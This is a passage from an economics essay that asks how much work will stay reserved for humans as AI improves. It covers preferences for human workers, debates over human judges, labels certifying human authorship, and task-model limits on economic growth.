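These answers are hard to take at face value because workers have an interest in believing that clients need them, and because the differences between occupations are strange. Barriers were most common in computer and mathematical occupations, at 78.2%, and least common in food preparation and serving, at 49.6%. We would expect the reverse if the desire for human contact were the main barrier. The figure for computer occupations had risen from 62.3% a year earlier. SHRM suggests that people who work closely with AI understand better why humans are indispensable, but people whose jobs are under threat may also look harder for reasons that they will be kept on.

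### One reserved task in a job

A worker in SHRM's survey could report a barrier whether clients wanted a human for all of her work or only a small part of it. Imas would count both jobs as relational. In an interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he calls the performer "the wrong reference class" and offers a doctor as a better example. The doctor fills out insurance documents, calls pharmaceutical companies and talks to patients. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, and patients would pay more to have a human do that part, Imas would place the doctor's job in the relational sector.

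The public seems comfortable with this kind of division. According to SUFE, about 94% of the people in Friis and Riley's survey favored using current AI to assist human workers.

Imas's doctor still counts as one whole job, like the judge who only decides and signs. If she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week giving diagnoses and support, only 10% of her time is reserved. She might use the other 36 hours for longer conversations with patients, or her hospital might employ fewer doctors.

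### From jobs to hours and wages

The main estimates measure the following:

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| SHRM | Jobs that clients' preferences would protect, according to workers | About 38% of jobs |
| Imas | People employed in broadly relational sectors | Nearly 50 million, about 31% of workers |
| Friis and Riley | Occupations that the public finds repugnant to automate | About 12% of occupations |
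| Shao and colleagues | Tasks that workers want AI to do "slightly" or less, on average | 6% of computer-based tasks |
| Trammell | Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.1% of GDP, under 0.6% in wages |

The 31% is based on a total of 160 million workers. SHRM equates 31.1 million jobs with 20% of employment, which implies about 155 million jobs, but its total leaves out the self-employed and farm workers. Official counts also differ because employer surveys count jobs while household surveys count people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) uses both. Ozimek cites 2.3 million waiter jobs from one source and 1.9 million waiters from another, and the figures differ partly because some people wait tables at two restaurants. The choice of total makes little difference here, since 50 million is 32% of 155 million and 31% of 160 million.

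The share of each job that needs a human matters far more. If a quarter of the hours need a human, the 31% falls to about 8%, and if a tenth do, it falls to 3%. The quarter is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real fraction.

Hours and wages can be included as well:

reserved share of wages = n × h × w × q,

where n is the share of workers in the relational sector, h is their average weekly hours divided by the average for all workers, w is their hourly pay divided by the average for all workers, and q is the fraction of their hours that needs a human. Suppose they work 30 hours a week when the average is 35, and earn 80% of the average hourly wage. With labor receiving 60% of national income, the share changes as follows:

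| Weighting | If all their hours need a human | If a quarter do |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker counts equally | 31% | 8% |
| By hours | 27% | 7% |
| By wages | 21% | 5% |
| As a share of national income | 13% | 3% |

Weighting by wages lowers the share here because the assumed pay is below average. It would also lower the share for a list with many waiters and childcare workers, but raise it for one with many doctors and judges. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which the public resists AI tend to pay more than others, so weighting could raise the share. The formula also values an hour of a doctor's paperwork as much as an hour with a patient, because her salary covers both.

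Measuring by spending gives yet another figure. If $15 of a $60 concert ticket goes to the musicians, we could count either $15 or $60 as spending on reserved work. Only the $15 matters for the labor share, but under Trammell's definition the whole concert is a human-intrinsic good. This is why his sector makes up 1.1% of GDP by output but less than 0.6% by wages.

### Measuring it task by task

Imas says in the interview that there are no data on which jobs are relational, and proposes to collect them with *conjoint analysis*. In this method, people choose between versions of a product that differ in price and other features, and researchers use many of these choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. Imas would compare a service produced entirely by machines with one in which a human does a single task, and measure how much more people would pay for the second.

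Take a medical appointment in which a doctor's time costs $2 a minute and a machine's costs almost nothing. A conjoint study might produce these results:

| Task | Doctor's time | Cost | Extra that patients would pay for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering the diagnosis | 15 minutes | $30 | $45 |
| Reading the scan | 10 minutes | $20 | $12 |
| Filling out insurance forms | 20 minutes | $40 | $1 |

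Only the diagnosis would stay with the doctor. Patients would also prefer her to read the scan, but they wouldn't pay enough extra to cover the cost of her time. So 15 of the 45 minutes, or a third, would remain human work. Repeating this calculation for other services, and weighting by the hours people spend on each task, would give an estimate of f for work reserved by preference.

But the average premium doesn't determine how many people would choose a human. If every patient would pay $45 extra for a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis, all of them would choose her if she cost $30 more. If half would pay $90 extra and the other half nothing extra, the average would still be $45, but only half would choose her. This is one reason Imas also wants to know the elasticity of demand, meaning how quickly people stop choosing the human as the price rises.

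He says that economists don't have these elasticities and aren't really tracking which jobs are appearing and disappearing. He complains that O\*NET, the government's list of tasks, is rarely updated and "super low quality". O\*NET rates how often workers do a task and how important it is, but it doesn't record how many hours they spend on it, so even with perfect data on preferences, researchers couldn't yet calculate what share of working time is reserved. Patel adds that nobody can survey demand for automated products that don't exist yet, such as a future drug, though those products will compete with human services for people's money.

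Conjoint studies usually involve hypothetical choices, so researchers would have to check some results against real purchases. The studies would also miss most work reserved by law, since clients may pay nothing extra for a signature they need only because a statute requires it. To include that work, researchers would need a list of the rules that require a human and a record of how long people spend complying with them.

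## Would the reservations survive far better machines?

Surveys and sales figures reflect attitudes toward current machines, which are improving quickly. Reservations by status don't depend on performance, since singing the Mass more beautifully would not bring a robot closer to ordination. Legal mandates last until legislators repeal them, which depends partly on voters' preferences and moral convictions. Those preferences and convictions are more vulnerable to improvements in machines, because a customer who insists on a human gives up more as machines get better and may eventually stop insisting.

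### How much would people give up?

Susskind thinks it unlikely that people will always want a human doctor or judge, no matter how good machines become. In economists' terms, he doubts that many people have a *lexicographic* preference for humans. A patient with such a preference would choose the worst human doctor over the best machine, and would compare success rates only among humans.

The city of Flint, Michigan, looks like a counterexample, though its residents may have acted out of distrust rather than a preference for human judgment. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) recounts that Flint had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig had a far lower success rate. Residents had good reason to doubt what officials told them about water, and a family whose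 house the software had passed over might still want its own pipe checked. The city went back to the software in 2019, after a legal settlement.

Restrepo makes a stronger claim than Susskind. He accepts that a therapist's human touch may be impossible to copy, but argues that enough computing power can make up for its absence, because "quantity has a quality all its own". He imagines an AI system that can do everything the world's best therapists can, knows the client perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether the client would still insist on a human, and whether anyone would keep sick children from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

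If human doctors cured 80 of every 100 children with some disease and an AI cured 95, few parents would insist on a human doctor, because doing so would leave 15 more children in every 100 sick. But parents could accept the AI's treatment and still want a nurse to sit with their child. Better machines would then shrink the part of the work that people reserve for humans without eliminating it.

Restrepo's argument also depends on machines being able to do better than people. No doctor can cure more than 100 children in 100, and many other services are already close to the best they can be. A robot could hardly pour beer well enough to win over customers who came to chat with the bartender. The argument is therefore much more convincing for diagnosis than for bars or concerts.

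### A high price or an infinite one

In Restrepo's model, the human touch raises α, the compute needed to replace a unit of human work, but leaves it finite. Suppose again that a unit of compute is worth $2 in other uses. Fifty units might match the advice a therapist gives in an hour, and another 150 might improve the service enough that the client no longer minds that the therapist isn't human. Then α is 200, and an hour of machine therapy costs $400.

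The therapist can therefore charge up to $400 an hour, compared with $100 if her clients didn't care who treated them. But that limit stays at $400 even if her clients become a hundred times richer, because above that price they would switch to the machine.

If α is infinite, the ceiling disappears and her pay could keep rising with her clients' incomes. Restrepo's proof that wages stop keeping up with output, and that labor's share of income falls toward zero, relies on every α being finite. Without that assumption, the labor share could still fall toward zero, for instance if people spent a shrinking part of their income on human therapists, but the price of compute would no longer make that inevitable.

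Clients may also differ. If one in twenty would never accept a machine, α is infinite for those clients and finite for the rest. Therapists would then have to make a living from that one in twenty or compete with the machine on price.

Tastes could also shift in favor of machines. Susskind suggests that people may come to value music because an AI made it, marveling that a system could draw on all of human experience while a composer has only one life to draw on. Buyers would then pay extra for the AI's music, and human composers would have to charge less or write better music to compete.

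### Wanting to be understood by something that feels

The best reply to Restrepo draws on Susskind's distinction between cognitive empathy, the ability to recognize what someone else is feeling, and affective empathy, the ability to feel it too. Machines are sometimes better than people at the first. But a grieving widow may want somebody to feel some of her sorrow, and a machine that is better at recognizing it doesn't give her that, so for her α is infinite unless computing power can produce feeling.

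This reply assumes that machines don't feel anything. Susskind states this assumption and expects no progress on affective empathy until machines are in some sense conscious. There is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. A conscious machine could satisfy a widow who wants to be understood by something that feels, but not one who wants another human being.

A grieving client's choice of therapist will depend more on what she believes about the machine than on whether it is conscious. She might be content with a chatbot that she wrongly thought felt her grief, and she would turn down a conscious machine that she wrongly thought felt nothing. She can't be sure what a human therapist feels either. At the end of a long day, he may recognize her sorrow without feeling much of it.

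In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found evidence of both kinds of empathy. People who described a difficult situation felt more heard after reading an AI's reply than after reading a human's, but felt less heard when they thought the reply came from AI. Better machines should be able to write even better replies, but that won't necessarily reduce the effect of the label, which depends on what people think a machine is.

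### Changing habits

People confided in machines long before the machines worked well. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a chatbot called ELIZA, which imitated a therapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023) repeats the story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him for privacy so that she could go on talking to it. Articles in medical journals suggested that overstretched clinics could use better versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum, who thought of ELIZA as largely a parody.

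Such conversations are now common. The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI and reported that users' symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average. The participants knew they were talking to software, yet rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

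This shows that many people are willing to confide in a machine, but not that they would choose it over a person. The comparison group in the trial was on a waiting list, not in human therapy. A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little, so some of its users would otherwise have talked to nobody. Four in five of the teenagers who used companions still spent more time with real friends than with the companions.

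Customer service has changed more visibly. Global call center employment grew for more than a decade, peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen 5.3%, according to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, October 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. But companies may also have been undoing their pandemic hiring, or moving customers to apps and websites. Some work may have gone abroad, since Philippine contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by their industry association's count (The Straits Times, November 2026).

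Even if chatbots caused the whole decline, that would be weak evidence that a preference for humans is fading. Most people who call about a lost parcel care more about getting it than about who answers, and the company, not the caller, decides whether a person or a chatbot does.

Attitudes can also change quickly once people get used to a technology. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, notes that Americans' approval of in vitro fertilization rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, and he thinks hostility to AI judges could fade in the same way. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that people who now want humans to make government decisions may in time call for AI to make them. The comparison with fertility treatment is imperfect, because the treatment gave parents the child they wanted, while a defendant who wants to be judged by another person doesn't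 get that from a machine, however familiar it becomes.

### Should a human judge?

Some people think that a human *ought* to make certain decisions, whatever anyone prefers. Susskind describes a Kantian view that people have a unique capacity for moral judgment because they are rational, and that a machine could only imitate that judgment. Courts have produced the most developed version of this debate.

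Volokh, a law professor, argues that we should judge an AI by its output, not its method. He proposes a contest in which an AI and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average judge's do, he thinks we should in principle let it decide cases, provided it is secure against hacking. If we care about mercy, the panel can score the opinions for compassion too. Volokh thinks we need compassionate judgments, even though the machine that writes them may not be compassionate.

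He expected businesses to try AI arbitration long before courts imposed AI judges. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing, although a human arbitrator still reviews and issues each award. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and predicts that machines will replace judges. He argues that textualists, who think judges should simply apply the words of a statute, have to welcome this if machines read statutes better.

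In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) argues for human judges. His first argument links human dignity to our ability to step back from our desires, weigh reasons and act on them. On this view, a court respects this ability in a defendant only if it decides her case on legal grounds and can explain them to her. A machine might reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, like the image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. The machine could then write a persuasive legal opinion unrelated to how it had decided. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) similarly objects that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

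Volokh replies that human judges often don't know why they reached a decision either, and write their reasons afterwards. That weakens the contrast, but Tasioulas can still say that a human judge is at least capable of deciding for the reasons she gives.

The argument from accountability is that somebody should answer for the decision. A judge can commit herself to the law, take responsibility for a particular sentence and face the person who receives it. The engineers who built an AI judge can answer for the system as a whole, but they did not decide this defendant's case and may never have heard of her. Tasioulas cites a psychologist's report that offenders she had worked with wanted a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. The psychologist disagreed with them, but Tasioulas thinks they had noticed something valuable.

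His third argument is about solidarity. The judge and the defendant are both people who can understand the law and have to live under it, and a trial lets them reason with each other. A machine has no conduct of its own to bring into line with the law.

Each of these arguments assumes that human judgment treats people with more respect, which is not always true. Huq points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger air your flaws and hastily rank you, and that an impersonal machine may do less harm to your dignity. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal, because nobody is subject to an official's discretion.

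Human discretion can also make decisions less consistent. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Huq finds no good general case for a right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He would still exclude machines from decisions that call for ethical judgment, which include much of what judges do. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and looks for other ways to protect human agency.

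### Which of these arguments depend on results?

According to Susskind, some level of machine performance will outweigh any moral argument for keeping a human, unless that argument gives no weight at all to results.

Suppose human courts wrongly convict 40 of every 1,000 innocent defendants. If a machine would wrongly convict 39, we might reasonably accept one extra wrongful conviction to have a judge who can answer for her decisions. If the machine would wrongly convict only one, keeping human judges would mean convicting 39 more innocent people, and very few would think accountability justifies that.

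Tasioulas accepts that better results could outweigh what we lose by giving up human judges, and says that whether they do will differ from one use of AI to another. His arguments therefore raise the standard a machine has to meet, but they don't permanently reserve judging for humans. A machine might meet that standard in traffic court long before it does in a murder trial.

Weizenbaum took a purely procedural view. In 1976 he wrote that computers ought not to take over some human functions, and that this had "nothing to do with what computers can or cannot be made to do". No number of wrongful convictions could count against this view, so in the example its holders would have to defend human courts to 39 innocent prisoners. Susskind grants that the view would survive any improvement in machines, but he expects its holders will eventually have to ask themselves whether they care about results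 after all.

Many procedural arguments also rely on claims about what machines are, a weakness that Susskind's test doesn't cover. Tasioulas thinks today's AI can't answer for a verdict because it can't weigh reasons and commit itself to the law. If a later machine could do both, his objections would be much weaker, even if its verdicts were no better than a human's. Only an argument that the judge must be human, rather than rational or conscious, avoids this problem, and anyone making it has to explain why being human matters in itself. The argument from solidarity probably comes closest to explaining this, if we think that members of a community should be judged by one another.

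For a moral argument to last, people also have to believe it. Friis and Riley's survey suggests that many people object on principle to automating some occupations, but the participants didn't have to weigh their answers against cases in which human judges or doctors had failed people.

### When nobody can tell who did the work

A preference for humans protects jobs only if buyers know who did the work. In the summer of 2025, a band called The Velvet Sundown attracted more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its creators admitted that AI had helped make the music. Some listeners may have preferred music made by humans and thought they were hearing it.

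As in Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games, a customer will pay h × p extra, where h is her premium for a human-made product and p is how likely she thinks it is that a human made it. Suppose h is $20 and using a human maker adds $12 to the cost. If she is certain that a human made the product, she will pay $20 extra and the maker earns a profit. If she thinks the chance is only 50%, she will pay $10 extra and an honest human maker loses money.

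The market can then collapse. In this example, honest makers can't cover their costs once p falls below 60%. Some of them leave, so a larger share of the remaining "human" products are fakes, and buyers trust the label even less. In 1970, George Akerlof described a similar process in the market for used cars. As machines improve, fakes become harder to spot, so human makers could lose this market even if buyers' tastes stayed the same.

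Certification can keep p high if cheating is risky enough. A cheat gains up to $20 per item, so if inspectors catch one fake in a hundred, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Deterring cheats costs a certifier less when there is something to inspect. Kosher certifiers, for example, send supervisors into kitchens, because the taste of the food doesn't reveal whether the cook followed the rules. But a novelist can retype a machine's draft in her own study, and the finished book may contain no sign that a machine wrote it.

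The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Writers certify their own work and may use AI for minor tasks such as spell-checking. The mark makes false claims easier to punish but not much easier to detect. Stricter schemes could require dated drafts or recordings of the writer at work, though machines could learn to fake those too.

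Any such label also needs a standard for how much human work is enough. A watch can be called "Swiss made" only if at least 60% of its manufacturing costs arise in Switzerland. A similar rule for human work would give producers a reason to automate any work beyond the required minimum, so even a trustworthy label could protect little work.

The alternative is to label the machines. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. But this relies on the honesty of sellers who profit by hiding the machine, whereas human makers have good reason to prove they did the work. If machines come to make most things, it will also be simpler to certify the ones people make.

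Some work doesn't need a label to show that a human is doing it. A concert audience can see the singer and a patient can see the nurse, at least until robots can pass for people. When law or status reserves a job for humans, there are usually records of who is qualified, so a litigant can check whether her judge holds office, and a diocese knows whom it has ordained. Songwriters, illustrators and online therapists have no such protection. Their customers may never meet them, and machines can already imitate much of what they send.

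## When does a small human-only share cap growth?

Suppose people permanently keep some tasks, and machines eventually do everything else in almost unlimited amounts. How rich the economy can become then depends on how well plentiful machine work can substitute for scarce human work, which growth economists usually describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Depending on σ, if people keep 10% of tasks, output might never exceed 10 times its starting level, or it might rise 100-fold or grow forever.

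### Deriving the ceiling

The standard task model treats output as a kind of average of all the tasks in the economy:

Y = [average of y^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where Y is total output and y is the amount of each task. The lower σ is, the closer this average stays to the scarcest task.

The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is then −1. Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/y over all the tasks. For example, an economy with ten tasks might have 100 workers, ten on each task, who each do one unit of work. Every y would be 10, so output would also be 10.

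Now machines take over nine tasks and do them in unlimited amounts, while the tenth stays with humans, so the human-only share, f, is 0.1. The 90 displaced workers move to the tenth task, where y rises from 10 to 100. For the nine machine tasks, 1/y falls to zero. The average of 1/y over all ten tasks is therefore a tenth of 1/100, or 1/1,000, and output is 1,000, which is 100 times what it was. Better machines can't raise it further.

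This rise combines two tenfold gains. Ten times as many people now do the human-only task, and the other nine tasks no longer limit output.

The same steps work for any σ below 1. Each human-only task gets 1/f times as much labor as before, and the machine tasks drop out of the average because their amounts are unlimited. Output can therefore rise at most by the factor

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If the displaced workers can't move, the ceiling is lower by a factor of 1/f, which in the example leaves only a tenfold rise. With free movement, the largest possible rise in output is:

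| Human-only share, f | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 7-fold | 16-fold | 102-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold | about 2,200-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold | about 22,000-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold | about 4.6 million-fold |

When σ is near 0, the scarcest task alone limits output, so the whole gain comes from moving workers. When σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling. With f at 10% and σ at exactly 1, each thousandfold increase in machine work raises output about 500-fold.

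In the example, buyers spend equally on all ten tasks at the start. In a real economy, f should be the share of spending that goes to human-only tasks before machines take over the rest.

The formula also assumes that everyone who loses work to a machine can move to a reserved task. But an accountant can't quickly become a priest or a judge. If half of the 90 displaced workers couldn't move to the tenth task, output could rise 55-fold instead of 100-fold.

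Another assumption is that people never get faster at the work they keep. If all human-only work sped up 30-fold, as the physician's insurance reviews did when they fell from 90 minutes to 3, a 100-fold ceiling would rise to 3,000-fold. Jurors and pilots can't speed up like that, so a law that fixes people's hours can limit growth far more than one that only requires their signature.

### How long can fast growth last?

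The ceiling limits how much output can rise in total, but not how quickly. A 100-fold rise over 20 years means growth of about 26% a year, while the same rise over a century means less than 5% a year.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the formula to argue that growth could be explosive even if people still hold some tasks that limit production. The paper defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year, a rate at which output takes about 18 years to rise 100-fold. Economists call such a rise a *level effect* because it lifts output once without permanently raising the growth rate. But a large enough level effect could keep growth explosive for a decade or two.

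Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this argument less than on their others. It requires machines to do an enormous amount of each task they take over. If machines did only ten times as much of each, output could rise at most tenfold. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers. They also had no good evidence on f, and they conceded that slow automation might spread the gains over many decades.

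They then consider the objection that people prefer humans for some tasks, such as playing chess. They guess that people would insist on humans for 5% to 10% of current tasks and that σ is about 0.7. Under those assumptions, output could rise by three or four orders of magnitude, so they conclude that such preferences are "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's guess for f is reasonable. The earlier illustration for the United States put reserved work at between 3% and 13% of national income, though that range also rested on assumptions. Their guess for σ matters more, and they offer no direct evidence for it. If σ is one-third and f is 25%, the ceiling is only 8-fold. They write that similar values could plausibly block explosive growth, but also that the rise would still be explosive if it took less than a decade. Both statements can be true because the growth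 rate depends on how long automation takes. An 8-fold rise would mean average growth of about 30% a year if it took eight years, but only about 7% if it took 30.

They also point out that a ceiling on GDP wouldn't necessarily limit physical production, because GDP values goods at the prices people pay. If people came to care little about additional machine-made goods, GDP might barely rise while energy use and chip production kept multiplying.

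### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, emphasize the opposite implication of the same mathematics. They argue that growth may be limited less by what we do well than by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call such tasks *weak links*.

In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The human-only share, f, never reaches zero, but the ceiling rises as f shrinks. If f falls by 1% a year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year. An economy can therefore be almost completely automated and still grow at an ordinary pace. If some tasks are permanently reserved, however, f eventually stops falling and this source of growth ends.

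Charles Jones of Stanford, one of the three economists, has since tried to measure these forces with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped doing so in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. These estimates are fragile because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as they measured, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

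They also calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts tomorrow. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and with σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer. If machines did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and σ were 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

Jones and Tonetti's result for a permanent human remainder is similarly modest. If machines did 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions give a rise of about 22,000-fold for the same 5% remainder. The gap comes from two differences. Jones and Tonetti's calculation keeps workers in their current tasks, and letting them move would multiply the gain by 20, to 72-fold. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 accounts for the rest.

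In Jones and Tonetti's full simulations, workers do move, and reserved tasks matter only late. They compare an economy in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people keep 3% of tasks forever. If automation continues as it has in the past, the two economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5% in 2075. Growth is slow over those decades because of tasks that machines haven't taken over yet, most of which nobody has reserved.

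The difference appears sooner in a faster scenario, in which all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in newer simulations from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). With full automation, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

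In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to this model's assumption that new ideas improve all kinds of machine work at once, because in practice companies would have strong incentives to work on whatever was holding output back. The objection is good for tasks that machines can't do yet. When a task is reserved for humans, inventors can't replace the person, but they can still help her work faster. Coey suggests modeling such tasks as joint work by people and machines, which would fit the physician with her three-minute reviews.

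Reserving tasks for humans can sacrifice a lot of output even if output never hits a ceiling. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* simulates a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost 100% of what it could have produced. Wages still grow exponentially, so people keep getting richer. But voters would have a growing reason to let machines do more, which is a problem for any legal mandate that sacrifices this much output.

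### Reserved work that growth can do without

A reserved task holds back growth only if growth requires more of it. Restrepo builds his model around this point. He calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't grow forever unless the amount or price of that work also rises without limit, and *supplementary* if output can grow forever while both stay within bounds.

His examples of bottlenecks include food and shelter, energy, science, logistics and national security. Among supplementary work he lists crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, and he suspects that academic economics belongs there too. People value all of these, but he thinks they wouldn't see a reduced supply as an absolute crisis. If the economy grew a thousandfold and hotels had no more human staff than today, many travelers would have to accept robot receptionists. They might dislike that, but factories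 would keep running.

Judges are harder to classify. Restrepo counts policing and the preservation of order as bottleneck work, and order is hard to keep for long without courts. A larger economy also has more contracts to dispute. But companies could take most of those disputes to AI arbitrators, leaving human judges with criminal trials and other cases that needn't grow with GDP. Restrepo says his examples are only illustrative, and that the boundary between bottleneck and other work will depend on future preferences and the available alternatives.

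Growth continues in his model because machines eventually take over every bottleneck. In the earlier example, automating a task costs $100 of compute per person-hour. If the task is a bottleneck and only people do it, its value rises as the rest of the economy grows, and using machines becomes worthwhile once that value passes $100. If the task is supplementary, its value may level off at $30, in which case automating it is never worth the cost.

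Once machines can expand all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute, and the people still doing $30 tasks don't slow that growth. Restrepo imagines society using its compute for projects such as fusion energy and defense against asteroids, while people still do the work in hospitality and live performance.

This argument relies on Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can replace any kind of human work, so it doesn't cover tasks for which buyers or the law rule out machines at any price. Growth continues as before if such a task is supplementary, but if it is a bottleneck, machines can't relieve it and his proof no longer holds.

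In the standard task model, all work is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition and none is supplementary, even when σ is above 1 and output has no ceiling. If people do a fixed amount of a task while output grows, the task's price rises in proportion to output raised to the power 1/σ. With σ at 2, a millionfold rise in output makes the task 1,000 times as expensive.

Work is supplementary only if there is some price at which buyers would rather go without more of it, however rich they are. That seems plausible for a hotel pianist. But Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they shift their spending toward services such as health care, entertainment and education. Restrepo's model leaves out this shift. A service that people would readily give up at today's incomes could become what they want most once machines have supplied everything else.

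Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, applies a similar idea to the weak-links debate. The post expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are things like energy instead of human labor. Dementia care and sport might stay human, but the post says growth doesn't require them.

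That is probably right about rockets and factories, since building more of them doesn't require more nurses or footballers. But Jones and Tonetti's model measures the value of everything the economy produces, including care. If families wanted human carers far more than additional machine-made goods, a thousandfold increase in factory output might not make them feel much richer. Whether reserved tasks limit growth therefore depends partly on whether growth means more physical production or more of what people value.

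### Which elasticity applies to reserved tasks?

Jones and Tonetti chose a σ of 0.3 partly because of research on how easily firms replace labor with capital. They cite a meta-analysis with an average estimate of 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

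Erdil and Besiroglu cite a different review, which found a plausible range for σ of 0.45 to 0.87 in the United States. If f is 10%, the ceiling is 66-fold at the bottom of that range and about 49 million-fold at the top. Even if we knew exactly how much work is reserved, we would therefore know little about the ceiling without a much better estimate of σ.

Jones and Tonetti find further support for a low σ in the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of income paid to computers in American business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. As with the 7Up in Trammell's example, we would expect this if σ is below 1.

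None of this evidence is about reserved tasks in particular. Studies of firms measure how easily they can switch production methods, and a car buyer doesn't care whether a robot welded the door. When a task is reserved by preference, the buyer does care, so σ depends on tastes as well as technology. It could be lower than the usual estimates because the buyer doesn't accept the machine's version, or higher because she can spend her money on something else. Someone who finds concerts too expensive can go to the cinema, whereas a carmaker can't replace a car's doors with more of another part.

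Experiments on the human premium don't provide σ either. They measure what people will pay today for a human-made print or game. Calculating the ceiling requires knowing what people would pay for another hour of human work after everything else had become a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful, and nobody has observed choices under those conditions. The formula also assumes that σ stays constant over that whole range, although existing estimates come from much smaller changes.

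Legal mandates may have little to do with tastes. If every insurance denial needs a physician's signature, software can't replace a missing signature, so σ between software and signatures is zero for denials. But that doesn't make σ zero for the whole economy, or even for the insurer, which can approve more requests if it runs short of physicians.

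## Does it matter where in the economy the reserved tasks sit?

Two hypothetical countries each permanently reserve 5% of their work for people. The first reserves concerts, sermons and funerals. The second requires a human inspector to pass every new machine before anyone can switch it on. The human-only share, f, is 0.05 in both, so the ceiling formula for a one-sector economy gives them the same limit. But the first country can keep building machines without more musicians, while the second can't add machines faster than its inspectors can pass them.

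The formula leaves out this difference because it combines everything an economy makes into one "output", which people either consume or invest. In his Forethought essay, Trammell calls this output an "awkward chimera of a thing". Treating it as a single product implies that making a new machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption, and that a shortage of human work limits the production of machines just as it limits concerts. But capital goods have become much cheaper relative to consumption goods in recent decades.

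We can avoid the problem by splitting the economy into three sectors. The consumption sector makes what people use themselves, such as meals, concerts and medical care. The capital goods sector makes the machines, chips, robots and buildings used to produce other things. The research sector finds better ways to make both. New machines and knowledge help produce more machines and knowledge, so a delay in either compounds, whereas a concert isn't used to produce anything else.

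### Machines that build machines

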